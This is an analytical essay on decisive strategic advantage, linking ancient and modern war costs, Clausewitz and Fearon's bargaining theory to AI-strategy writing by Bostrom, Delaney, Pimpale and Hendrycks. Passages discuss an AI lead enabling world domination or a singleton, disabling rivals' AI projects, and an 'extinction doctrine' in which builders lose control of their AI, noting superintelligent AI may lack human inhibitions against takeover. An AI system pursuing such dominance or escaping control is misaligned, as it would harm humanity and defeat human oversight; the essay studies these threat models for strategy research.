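# Decisive strategic advantage and the cost of winning

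## Victory, objectives and costs

A Pyrrhic victory leaves the winner worse off for having won. The phrase comes from Pyrrhus, king of Epirus in north-western Greece, who fought a Roman army at Asculum in southern Italy in 279 BC. Plutarch's *Life of Pyrrhus* describes two days of fighting. On the first, Pyrrhus had to fight beside a fast river with wooded banks, where his cavalry and elephants were useless, and nightfall ended the battle without a result. On the second, he seized the bad ground early, made the Romans fight on level ground and broke them with his elephants. Six thousand Romans died, by one ancient historian's count, and Pyrrhus lost 3,505 men, by his own record. When someone congratulated him, he reportedly answered that one more such victory would leave him "utterly ruined".

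On those figures, Pyrrhus lost far fewer men than the Romans did, but he struggled to replace them. He had lost a great part of the force he brought to Italy and nearly all his friends and generals, he had nobody left to summon from home, and his Italian allies were losing interest. Rome quickly refilled its ranks. Pyrrhus had also not got what he was fighting for. The Romans had told him before the battle that they would not discuss peace until he left Italy, and defeat only made them angrier. The evidence for all this is shaky. Plutarch wrote nearly four centuries later, and he also reports a rival account by the historian Dionysius, in which the armies fought one drawn battle and more than fifteen thousand men fell in total.

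The word "victory" tends to obscure the difference between how reliably a power can get what it wants from its rivals and how much it loses in the process. A state could be almost certain to win a war and still be better off not fighting it. Students of war have long known this. Writers on artificial intelligence have had to face it more recently, because some of them expect that the first state to build a superintelligent AI could defeat anyone.

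### Object and effort

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer in the Napoleonic Wars, set out the classic rule for how much a state should sacrifice in war. He argued in *On War* that war serves a political object, and that the value of this object determines how large the sacrifice should be and how long it should last. Bartholomees (2008) concludes from this in *Theory of Victory* that a state has to stop fighting once the effort exceeds the value of the objective.

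A little notation makes the rule easier to use. Let *V* be the value of the objective to a state, over and above what the state would have without fighting. Let *p* be the probability that fighting secures the objective, and *C* the expected cost of the fight. War makes sense for the state only if

*pV* > *C*.

Reliability, *p*, is the probability of winning, *V* is the value of victory, and *C* is its expense. Even when *p* is 1, fighting is worthwhile only if *V* exceeds *C*. If a disputed province is worth 10 to a state and the war for it would cost 15, a guaranteed victory leaves the state 5 worse off.

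When applying the rule during a war, a government should weigh only future losses and spending against what it can still win, because it cannot recover the men and money already lost. A state can therefore be right to continue a war that it should not have started.

In practice, *V* changes while governments are making this calculation. Bartholomees, a military historian at the US Army War College, points out that the European powers could have settled the immediate disputes of 1914 without four years of total war, but their aims grew with their military effort. As an example, *How do wars end?* (Strachan, 2026) describes how Britain, France and Russia promised one another in September 1914 not to make a separate peace. Holding the alliance together then meant enlarging its aims, to the point where Britain accepted Russia's claim to Istanbul in March 1915.

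It is also unclear who weighs the costs against the objectives. Clausewitz associated passion with the people, chance with the armed forces and reason with the government. Strachan uses this division to observe that the three groups may be ready for peace at different times. In 1917 hungry and exhausted populations began to see revolution as a way out of the war, while their governments resolved to fight on. A year later the German government sought peace terms, although its army disputed that it had lost.

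### Three meanings of "decisive"

Writers on strategy apply the word "decisive" to battles, to victories and to advantages, and it means something different each time.

A decisive battle settles a campaign but may not end the war. At Midway in June 1942, the US Navy destroyed most of Japan's offensive carrier force and ended its eastward expansion, but the Pacific War went on for another three years. In 1870, the Prussian army beat the French so badly at Sedan that Emperor Napoleon III lost his throne, but the French carried on the war without him. Strachan thinks this has become the usual pattern. He argues that since the eighteenth century, the outcome of wars has depended more and more on which side exhausts its economy and society first, and that battles are steps in that process. The U.S. Marine Corps (1997) similarly teaches its officers that winning in combat does not guarantee winning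 the war, and that strategic success means attaining political aims and protecting national interests.

A decisive victory, in the fuller sense, achieves the political aim. Bartholomees retells an exchange after the Vietnam War in which an American colonel remarked that the United States had won all the battles, and a North Vietnamese officer replied that this might be so but was irrelevant. During the Cold War, theorists of limited war worried more about escalation to a nuclear exchange than about winning, and decisive victory went out of fashion. The strategist Colin Gray wrote the best-known modern defence of the idea, *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory* (2002). He argued that war can still decide things, and examined decisiveness at the operational, strategic and political levels. He also warned against treating it as all or nothing, because lesser results, which he called "strategic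 success" and "strategic advantage", may serve a government's policy well enough.

According to Bartholomees, Gray measures achievement and decisiveness on separate scales. In his own version, Bartholomees defines achievement as how far a state carried out its strategy, both on the battlefield and in the immediate politics. He defines decisiveness as the war's effect on the underlying dispute, which ranges from resolving it fully to making it worse. The Allies of 1918 rated very high on achievement but, as it turned out, low on decisiveness.

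Neither scale measures cost, but Bartholomees thinks cost affects whether a state has won. He cites the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart, who considered a victory useless if it broke the winner's economy, military or society. This use of the word is reasonable, but it makes it awkward to describe a power that got everything it fought for at too high a cost. That is a reason to judge separately whether a state won and whether the cost was too high.

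Gray's "strategic advantage", which is a result of war, can be confused with the "decisive strategic advantage" of recent writing on AI, which a state has before any fighting and perhaps without any. The AI term means a lead so large that its holder has a negligible chance of failing to achieve its strategic objectives against any adversary. Oscar Delaney, who writes on AI strategy, uses "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a lead that lets its holder achieve them at negligible cost to itself.

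Calling an advantage decisive is a forecast, which nobody can check until the holder uses the advantage. Historians can say what Midway settled because they are looking back on it. A forecast can also be right about the fighting but wrong about what follows. American planners in 2003 correctly expected to beat Iraq's army, but, as Strachan notes, they were wrong to expect Iraqis to give the invaders a rapturous welcome.

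### What winning costs, and who pays

Acquiring an advantage takes money, materials and skilled people that a state could have employed elsewhere. Using it may bring casualties, retaliation and lost trade. Keeping what the state gains may take garrisons, subsidies and years of policing people who do not want to be governed from abroad.

Napoleon's war in Spain shows that keeping a conquest can take far more resources than making it. *The Limits of Victory* (Levine, 2022) recounts how clear conventional victories let Napoleon put his brother on the Spanish throne in 1808. Spanish irregulars, working with regular forces, then wore down the French for years, and between 1810 and 1812 France deployed more than 350,000 troops to the peninsula. Napoleon abdicated in April 1814 and later blamed "that miserable Spanish affair" for his fall. Keeping control was difficult even inside France. The revolutionary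 government had brutally suppressed a revolt in the western region of the Vendée in the 1790s, but the region rose again in 1815, and 30,000 soldiers who might have reinforced Napoleon's outnumbered army at Waterloo went west to deal with it.

Levine, a US Marine Corps captain, concludes that governments should ask whether a war advances the state's interests at a tolerable cost, not whether it can end in decisive victory. This is Clausewitz's rule with more emphasis on cost, and the Napoleonic cases support it well. Levine's further claim that no decisive engagement can permanently secure a state's interests is harder to accept, because Rome permanently ended the threat from Carthage in 146 BC by destroying the city, annexing its territory and killing or enslaving its whole population. Permanent victories have tended to require violence that most governments would not choose or superiority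 that few have had.

The timing of a cost affects which decisions it should influence. A state should consider the cost of building an advantage when it decides whether to seek one, but by the time it decides whether to use the advantage, that cost has already been incurred. The cost of keeping a conquest should count in both decisions, but it comes last, after the leaders have committed themselves, and is the easiest to underestimate.

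A war can also harm a state, its leaders and its population to different degrees. Saddam Hussein's army suffered a huge defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, but his regime survived, and since survival had become his objective, he could claim to have won. Napoleon III lost his throne after his defeat at Sedan, while France kept fighting. When Napoleon I overran Italy and Spain, many princes were willing to negotiate in the hope of keeping their crowns, while their subjects lived under French occupation. A claim that a state could use some advantage with little loss is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the loss would be small for the state's treasury and armed forces, for the leaders who give the order, or for the population. Even then, strategists who make such claims usually count only the winner's losses and leave out the people on the losing side. Levine puts the deaths in Haiti's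 war of independence at 50,000 French troops and 200,000 Black and mixed-race inhabitants.

### Deterrence and nuclear weapons

Deterrence means preventing an act by making it look futile or too costly. A country relies on deterrence by denial if it fortifies its coast so heavily that no landing could succeed, and on deterrence by punishment if it would respond to a landing by bombing the invader's cities. In the notation above, denial lowers *p* and punishment raises *C*.

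An attacker with better weapons can overcome deterrence by denial, because better weapons raise its chance of success. Deterrence by punishment can work even when the defender has no hope of winning, as long as the defender can hurt the attacker badly enough and the attacker believes the defender will do so.

Nuclear weapons made punishment central to strategy. A first strike is an attack meant to disarm an opponent by destroying its weapons before it can launch them. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive. Deterrence depends on the second-strike force, so its ability to survive matters more than the size of the original arsenal. A thousand missiles in silos that the enemy can find and destroy may deter less than a handful of submarines that it cannot find. Under mutual assured destruction, each side could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker's society,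 so neither would gain by attacking.

Scholars have applied this vocabulary to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history or strategy. In one of them, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues directly adapt mutual assured destruction, arguing that rival states may hesitate to bid for dominance if they can attack one another's critical AI infrastructure. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI has uses across the economy and is much harder to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because researchers also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

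### Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that exceeds them in every strategically important domain. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. At present, the supply of human experts limits that research. If AI could do most of it, factors such as computing power and energy would still limit progress, but AI might ease those limits too, for instance by speeding up chip design and manufacture.

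*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI to improve so quickly that even a small lead becomes one nobody can close, since the best AI would also be the best at improving itself. The leader would then use its AI to develop and mass-produce new weapons, including cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation and defences that stop its missiles. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect equally rapid improvement, but they think the builders will lose control of their AI, in which case no state wins. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor the military technology to prevail over all the others.

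In the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the leading power could neutralise any adversary "with little or no cost to itself". This combines a claim about *p* with a claim about *C*. Having more and better weapons is good evidence that the leader would win, but weaker evidence that *C* would be low, because *C* also depends on what the loser could still do afterwards.

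## Decisive and overwhelming advantage defined

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He was asking whether an intelligence explosion would leave the world with one superintelligent power or many. He wrote that a project has a DSA if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

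This definition requires only the ability to dominate the world. It doesn't specify how the holder would do so, how long it would take or what it would cost. Domination need not mean conquest. Bostrom thought that a holder might use its lead to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to solve all major global coordination problems. A singleton could be a tyranny, a dominant AI, a democracy or a set of global norms with effective enforcement. The holder must be able to act as a single agent. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide for a reading group on the book, points out that the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity and still have no DSA, because different parties might control different copies.

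A fairly short lead might be enough to give a project a DSA. Bostrom imagined two projects that each need twelve months to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with one starting six months before the other. Progress is slow for the first nine months and then speeds up, because the AI has begun to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months in and still three months from the point where progress speeds up. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a DSA, even though the two projects had overlapped for half a year.

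### Why a holder might not use it

Bostrom asked separately whether the holder of a DSA would use it to form a singleton, and gave several reasons why a human organisation might not. People and governments usually gain less from each extra unit of wealth or territory than from the one before. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of becoming ten times larger, although both bets break even on average. In decision theory terms, their utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome based on how much they value it, are bounded or do not simply add up resources.

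They may also not be trying to maximise anything. Some organisations settle for a good enough result, and some refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. Uncertainty also deters people, since even successful revolutions often fail to achieve what their leaders promised.

Conspirators also have to worry about one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred take power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a good reason to stick to the existing rules.

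Bostrom's final reason was cost. He thought that the United States might have been able to form a singleton while it alone had nuclear weapons, but that conquering the world by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkably costly. Better technology could lower that cost. He imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others "at the press of a button", without killing or injuring anyone and with almost no damage to infrastructure or the environment. A first strike would then be much more tempting. He also imagined a country whose propaganda was so effective that most people elsewhere would willingly lay down their arms.

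These reasons affect different parts of the rule that fighting makes sense only if *pV* > *C*. Diminishing returns reduce *V*, the value of winning. Uncertainty reduces *p*, the chance of getting what one wanted. Rivalry among the conspirators means that those who take the risk may not enjoy *V*. A government that refuses to do certain things, whatever it would gain, is not following the rule. The button affects only *C*. Bostrom expected all these inhibitions to be weaker if a superintelligent AI held the advantage rather than a human organisation.

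Bostrom counted cost among the reasons for not using a DSA, so a state can have a DSA in his sense even if using it would be ruinous.

### Negligible failure and negligible cost

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025) distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which gives its holder a negligible chance of failing against any adversary, from an overwhelming strategic advantage (OSA), which makes the cost to its holder negligible. The article reviews the case for "mutual assured AI malfunction", the idea that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects before it could reach superintelligence alone. That case depends partly on China expecting the United States to use a DSA against it. Delaney replies that even with a DSA, the United States might lose more than it gained by disempowering China.

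Delaney names three costs that could separate a DSA from an OSA in a confrontation with China. The United States might have to divert resources from explosive AI-driven growth and might miss out on gains from trade, and its cities would be at some risk if China's nuclear arsenal had not been fully incapacitated.

Diverted resources and lost trade are opportunity costs, and they depend on what the state could otherwise have had. A country whose economy doubles every year gives up far more by spending a year on a confrontation than one whose economy grows by 2 per cent. Damage to cities is unlikely, but the loss would be so enormous that even a very small chance of it could outweigh everything else.

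Political scientists found that measuring power required both the likelihood of success and its cost. In the 1950s several of them, including Robert Dahl, proposed measuring A's power over B by roughly how much A can raise the probability that B does what A wants. The economist John Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining*, added opportunity costs to the measure. An employer who can always get a worker to stay late by paying her a month's wages has less power over her than one who only has to ask, although both always succeed.

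Delaney's DSA is weaker than Bostrom's in one respect, because a state's strategic objectives may fall well short of dominating the world. An OSA is less benign than Bostrom's button, which harms nobody, because it only has to keep its holder's own losses low. A state that could kill millions of people abroad without any consequences at home would have an OSA, unless it counted those deaths as a loss to itself.

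### Reliability and cost together

A lead can be reliable or unreliable, and using it can bring small or large losses. Bostrom's button is reliable and brings small losses. In an analysis of the AI race for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz describes a future United States that would be sure to win a war against all the BRICS countries, including China and Russia, but would suffer sizable losses. He also cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, which brought large losses and failed to change the regime or secure victory for a preferred faction.

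Cyberattacks meant to disable a whole society cost much less than an invasion, but they are unreliable. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that none has come close to disabling a society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every incentive to use all the cyberweapons it has.

| | Cheap for the holder | Costly for the holder |
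|---|---|---|
| Reliable | OSA: Bostrom's country that can disarm all others with a button | DSA without OSA: a United States sure to defeat the BRICS countries, but with sizable losses |
| Unreliable | Neither: cyberattacks meant to disable a whole society | Neither: the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq |

The two reliable examples are imaginary, unlike the two unreliable ones. Historical examples of a state that could count on beating any adversary are hard to find, so most claims about what a DSA would be like rest on thought experiments.

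The cost here has to be the expected cost before the attempt, averaged over success and failure. A hacker who fails is usually no worse off, but an army that fails may be destroyed.

A state can also often raise its chance of success, for instance by sending more troops, which increases both *p* and *C*. A lead is therefore more accurately described as a curve showing how the chance of success rises with the amount spent. A state has a DSA if the curve gets very close to 1 at a level of spending the state could manage, and an OSA if it gets there when the state has spent almost nothing.

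Secrecy also affects the cost of winning. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that still work when everyone knows about them, such as nuclear weapons, from those that rivals could neutralise if they found out, such as a hidden swarm of drones. A state can reveal a nuclear arsenal, threaten to use it and perhaps never have to, but it gains nothing from a secret swarm unless it attacks and bears the cost of doing so.

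### A gamble that paid off

Weisiger argues that Germany did not have a decisive advantage over France in 1940, even though its conquest was a spectacular success. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come and sent their armoured forces through the Ardennes, a hilly and wooded region of Belgium and Luxembourg, while French and British troops advanced into the Low Countries. If the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner and moved those troops towards the Ardennes, they could have encircled the attackers. Weisiger concludes that an artificial general intelligence might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have been a gamble.

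His reasoning comes from game theory. Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern route, and wins only if the defender's reserves are on the other one. If the defender decides by tossing a coin, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of winning whichever route it picks. Greater intelligence does not help the attacker, because the coin tosses have no pattern to discover.

The argument is sound, but it covers only advantages in planning. The attacker could do better than 50 per cent if it could see where the reserves were or had enough force to win on either route. People who expect superintelligence to bring a DSA usually have advantages like these in mind, such as sensors that make the battlefield transparent and large numbers of new weapons. Weisiger doubts that these would be decisive either, because armies quickly develop countermeasures, as both sides in Ukraine have done by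 using jamming and netting against drones. This prediction about how fast the weaker side could adapt is less certain than the point about the coin.

The political theorist Keith Dowding similarly distinguished power from luck. According to *Power and luck* (2012), he defined an actor's power as its probability of getting what it wants across all the situations that differ from the real one only in what other people prefer. Someone who succeeds because others happen to want the right things is lucky. For a test of strategic advantage, it makes sense to vary the opponents' decisions as well as their preferences, because a state with a DSA would win whatever its opponents did, whereas Germany in 1940 needed the Allied commanders to make a particular mistake.

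A single victory is therefore weak evidence of reliability, though several are stronger. One commenter on Grace's guide proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas as an example of a DSA. The commenter argued that a few hundred men, first under Cortés and then under Pizarro, had defeated empires of millions, and that doing so twice could not have been a fluke. Others objected that the Spaniards had taken leaders hostage, gained many local allies and unwittingly brought diseases to which they themselves were immune.

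Disease is a stronger objection than the allies and hostages, since making alliances and seizing leaders are ways of using an advantage. The sociologist Dennis Wrong defined power as the capacity to produce "intended and foreseen" effects on others, and Who Rules America's *Studying power* explains that he added those words to exclude accidental success. By that standard, epidemics that the Spaniards neither planned nor understood do not count as power. If disease helped in both conquests, the second conquest was also not an independent test of the first.

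### Decisive for what, and against whom

*Strategic advantage in a competitive age* (Black, Dascalu and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British Ministry of Defence, defines a position of strategic advantage as one in which an actor is more likely than others to achieve its objectives in a given contest, crisis or conflict. This is a low bar, since a state with a 30 per cent chance of success has an advantage over one with a 20 per cent chance. The study also emphasises that advantages depend on the situation and can be short-lived. The same is true of decisive advantages, although the word "decisive" makes them sound absolute.

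A lead that is decisive for one objective may be useless for another. The United States quickly drove the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq from power in 2001 and 2003 but could not impose the form of government it wanted on either country. Weisiger points out that it did not fail for lack of military capacity. Mateusz gives the more extreme example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people have stone-age technology and have met outsiders' attempts at contact with violence. Modern weapons have not made it possible to establish friendly contact with them in a morally acceptable way. As Mateusz acknowledges, industrialised countries have little to gain from the island and have not tried very hard, so the case is better evidence about objectives that need the other side's cooperation than about the limits of technology in general.

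Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed mutual assured AI malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), distinguish two levels of ambition. The lower, "subnuclear dominance", means superiority in conflicts below the nuclear threshold, and leaves other states' nuclear deterrents in place. *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, in which Hendrycks defends the proposal, describes the higher, a "strategic monopoly", as complete power to shape the world's fate. Whether a lead is decisive depends on what the state wants to do with it. A state with subnuclear dominance could probably win a border war or a naval confrontation, but it could not safely try to overthrow the government of another nuclear power.

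Whether an advantage is decisive depends just as much on the opponent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a DSA over competitors with today's AI but not over competitors whose AI is only slightly behind. The same system could therefore be decisive against most of the world but not against the one rival its owner worries about. Because Delaney's definition covers "any adversary", a state that could easily defeat every country except one would not have a DSA.

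The same advantage can also be decisive for one actor and not for another. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed to Grace's guide, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A national project with a hundred times the budget could reach the same output with a 100-fold increase. One reader objected that the team would not have to outproduce the whole world, because being stronger than the world's main armies might be enough. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought others were more likely to seize a productive company's assets than the company was to seize theirs.

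### Permanence and political will

Writers disagree about how long an advantage must last to count as a DSA. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, in which a DSA is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. Bostrom did not require the advantage to last indefinitely. He thought that a leader with a DSA might use a temporary lead to disable competing projects and so make its control permanent.

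Bostrom's approach is more useful for predicting what states will do. If a lead will disappear in two years, its holder has a reason to act quickly, and the definition should not exclude such cases. Patell and Guest themselves write that adversaries might expect an American DSA to be only temporary, a natural use of the term that their own definition rules out. Requiring permanence also makes a DSA much harder to recognise, since nobody can check whether a lead will last indefinitely.

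Pimpale instead says that an actor has a DSA if it has both the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop all others from developing stronger technology than it has, while continuing to develop its own. He gives the example of a biological weapon that would kill 99 per cent of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might be willing to use it, but a democratic country would not, so the weapon could give a DSA to the group but not to the country. Pimpale argues that a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as a decisive advantage.

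Pimpale's definition of a DSA does not require violence. If a group of countries set up a joint AI project by treaty, with severe penalties for any country that broke away, the project's leaders would have a DSA under his definition. Building an institution around an advantage may be the easiest way to use it.

Including political will makes sense when listing the ways an actor might realistically take over the world, but it causes trouble for most other purposes. A country could gain or lose a DSA at an election without any change in its weapons. Its rivals would also have to judge its intentions, which are the hardest part to observe, before they could say whether it had a DSA. Patell and Guest point out that leaders and their aims can change, so a rival may not be reassured even if it believes the present government is peaceful. Bostrom separates ability from use, so a rival can assess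 what a state could do before judging its intentions.

### When low cost is itself an objective

The hardest problem for Delaney's distinction is that almost every state wants to keep its cities intact and its people alive. If these are among its strategic objectives, a state that defeats its rival but loses a city has failed to achieve one of them. A state that runs a real risk of losing a city therefore has a more than negligible chance of failure, so it does not have a DSA. Once avoiding such losses is an objective, any state with a DSA can also be confident of winning without them, and little distinguishes a DSA from an OSA.

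Delaney's article already has this problem, because it treats surviving Chinese warheads both as evidence against a DSA and as compatible with one. Delaney first says that superintelligence might not give the United States a DSA, because dozens of Chinese warheads could survive an attack and be launched in retaliation. Later, Delaney lists the danger from surviving warheads as a cost that the United States might have to bear even with a DSA.

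Even then, the two concepts still differ, because an unlikely loss may be very large. Suppose victory is worth 10 to a state, which regards any chance of failure below one in a thousand as negligible. If an attack carries a one-in-two-thousand chance of a loss of 40,000, the state has a DSA even when avoiding that loss is one of its objectives. But the expected loss is 20, twice the value of victory.

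One way to repair the definitions is to limit the damage that a state with a DSA can suffer in winning. Patell and Guest say that a state can have a DSA only if the expected harm from retaliation is below "unacceptably disastrous levels". Similarly, Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says that a state able to disable every other nuclear arsenal at once would have a DSA if it did not suffer "unacceptable damage" in return. A DSA would then mean winning with tolerable damage, and an OSA would mean winning with almost none. Mateusz sets a stricter limit, since he does not regard a sure victory with sizable losses as decisive.

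The weakness of this repair is that people disagree about what is acceptable. A dictator who did not care how many citizens died could have a DSA when a democratic government with the same weapons did not. The definition would also depend on political will again, since a state could acquire a DSA simply by wanting victory more and therefore tolerating more damage.

For the purposes of a DSA, it is better to limit a state's strategic objectives to what it wants from its rivals, for example that they disarm, give up territory or stop developing AI. The attempt's effects on the state's own population, cities and wealth then count as costs. This fits Delaney's three costs, all of which fall on the United States.

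Some objectives also seem to belong among the costs. A state might attack a rival because it fears the rival will one day destroy its cities. The outcome should then be compared with what would have happened without the attack. Removing a danger that already existed is part of the objective, and any harm the attack provokes is a cost. A state that destroyed its rival's arsenal but lost a city to the last few missiles would have achieved its objective at a terrible cost, which is also how most people would describe it.

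The division fails only when retaliation does so much damage that the state can no longer keep what it has won.

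## Why a side certain to win may still prefer a settlement

A state that is sure to win a war can fight for everything it wants, or it can accept part of it without fighting. The rule that war makes sense only if *pV* > *C* leaves out the second option, because it compares war with having no deal. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compared war with the deals the two sides could make instead. He reasoned that because both sides lose lives and money in a war, they would have been better off agreeing to its result at the start, whatever that result was. He therefore asked what stops governments from doing this.

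His article changed how political scientists explain war. Lake and Wan (2025) write in *Paradigm Shift* that scholars used to look for the gain that made a war worth its cost to the victor, but now usually treat war as a failure of bargaining. One of the puzzles these scholars study bears directly on decisive strategic advantage. If one side will clearly win, why doesn't the other give in at once and spare them both the cost of fighting?

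### The bargaining range

Suppose that states A and B disagree over how to divide something worth 1, such as a province. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A *cA* and B *cB*, measured as fractions of the prize's value. Suppose that both states are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff.

In a war, A gets 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and loses *cA* from fighting either way, so war is worth *p* − *cA* to A on average. B gets 1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses *cB* from fighting, so war is worth 1 − *p* − *cB* to B on average.

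Now suppose that a settlement gives A a share *x* and leaves B with 1 − *x*. A prefers the settlement to war if *x* is more than *p* − *cA*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *cB*, which is the same as saying that *x* is less than *p* + *cB*. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement in which

*p* − *cA* < *x* < *p* + *cB*.

This is the bargaining range. Its width is *cA* + *cB*, the total cost of the war, so some settlement is better for both sides whenever fighting costs them anything. A change in *p* moves the range up or down without removing it. This is why Lake and Wan write that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is.

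Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100, each of whom can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to fighting.

Because each side's cost is a fraction of the prize's value, it depends on the stakes as well as the damage. If a war would cost state A $3 billion, *cA* is 0.30 when the prize is worth $10 billion and 0.003 when it is worth $1 trillion. A state with little to gain can therefore have a high *cA* even against an enemy that can barely hurt it.

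### When victory is almost certain

Suppose A's probability of winning, *p*, is 0.99. If its cost of fighting, *cA*, is 0.02, war is worth 0.97 to A, and A will reject any offer below that. If *cA* is 0.30, war is worth only 0.69. A is just as likely to win, but it would now do better to accept 0.70 of the prize than to fight for all of it. In Delaney's terms, A comes close to having an OSA in the first case and has a DSA without an OSA in the second.

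How much B has to give up therefore depends on A's costs of war as well as its probability of victory. If B offers 0.70 and refuses to go any further, A can credibly threaten war to get more only if its costs are low. If they are high, fighting would leave A worse off than accepting the offer.

B may still concede everything. Fighting would give it 0.01 − *cB* on average, which is negative if *cB* is above 0.01. Most wars cost the loser far more than a hundredth of what is at stake, so a state facing almost certain defeat will usually prefer surrender to war. The formula puts the upper end of the range at *p* + *cB*, but A cannot get more than the whole prize, so the range stops at 1. With *cA* at 0.30, both sides prefer any settlement that gives A more than 0.69 of the prize, up to all of it, over war.

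Where they settle within that range depends partly on which side has to choose between war and peace. In Fearon's basic model, A seizes as much as it likes and B decides whether to fight over it. A takes everything, and its own costs make no difference, because B would have to start the war. In Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), B makes a final offer and A then decides whether to attack. B offers just enough to make peace as good as war for A, and keeps 0.31. So A's costs protect B best when A cannot get what it wants without attacking, for example when it wants B to dismantle its own weapons.

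American policy in 2003 shows that the winner's expected cost can matter. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) ask why the United States invaded Iraq but not North Korea, which, unlike Iraq, had a nuclear weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders expected to beat Iraq at low cost. North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons alone. The comparison does not isolate the effect of cost, because Debs and Monteiro also think that a nuclear-armed North Korea would have changed the balance of power less than a nuclear-armed Iraq.

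### Disagreement about who would win

If a bargaining range nearly always exists, something must prevent states that go to war from finding a settlement within it or keeping to one. Fearon considered three explanations: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

States have private information about their weapons, plans and willingness to fight. Suppose a secret weapon gives A a 0.99 chance of winning, but B does not know about it and puts A's chance at 0.60. If *cB* is 0.20, B will concede at most 0.80. An A with costs of 0.02 insists on at least 0.97, so they fight. An A with costs of 0.30 would accept anything above 0.69, so the two could settle on 0.75. In general, a deal is possible if the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the combined cost of war. The higher the winner's costs, therefore, the more the loser can misjudge the odds without ruling out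 a deal.

A could tell B about the weapon, but B would have little reason to believe it, since a weaker A would make the same claim. Proving the claim might also show B how to defend itself. Fearon thinks Japan had this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's. The Russians would not have believed Japan's boasts about the quality of its army, and if Japan had explained its plan of attack, the plan might no longer have worked. Pimpale's hidden drone swarm might also stop working if it were revealed.

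Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, show that uncertainty can lead to war even if nobody is overconfident. In their example, a country is equally likely to be strong, with a three-in-four chance of winning a war, or weak, with a one-in-four chance, and its opponent cannot tell which. To be sure of peace, the opponent has to offer what a strong country would demand, which is three-quarters of the prize minus the cost of war. A weak country will pretend to be strong to get the same offer. The opponent is then left with a quarter of the prize plus the cost of war. If it fights instead, it has an even chance of winning overall, so fighting is better for it when war costs each side less than an eighth of the prize.

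Uncertainty about B's willingness to fight matters much less when both sides know that A will almost certainly win. Even if A demands everything, B will fight only if its costs are below 0.01. The more serious danger is that B doesn't know how strong A is.

Fearon himself doubted that private information about military strength explains many wars. If it did, an opponent's firmness in a crisis should sometimes lead leaders to conclude that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this. He suspected that when leaders disagree about the odds, it is more often because war is too complicated for them to judge.

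Information problems are also a poor explanation for long wars, since fighting soon shows each side how strong the other is. Powell adds that learning the truth can make war more likely. As Britain became surer of Hitler's aims in 1939, it became more determined to fight him. In a model where uncertainty is the only obstacle to a settlement, Britain would have conceded what he wanted once it learned what that was.

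### Deals that neither side can trust

In a commitment problem, both sides want a deal, but it fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to.

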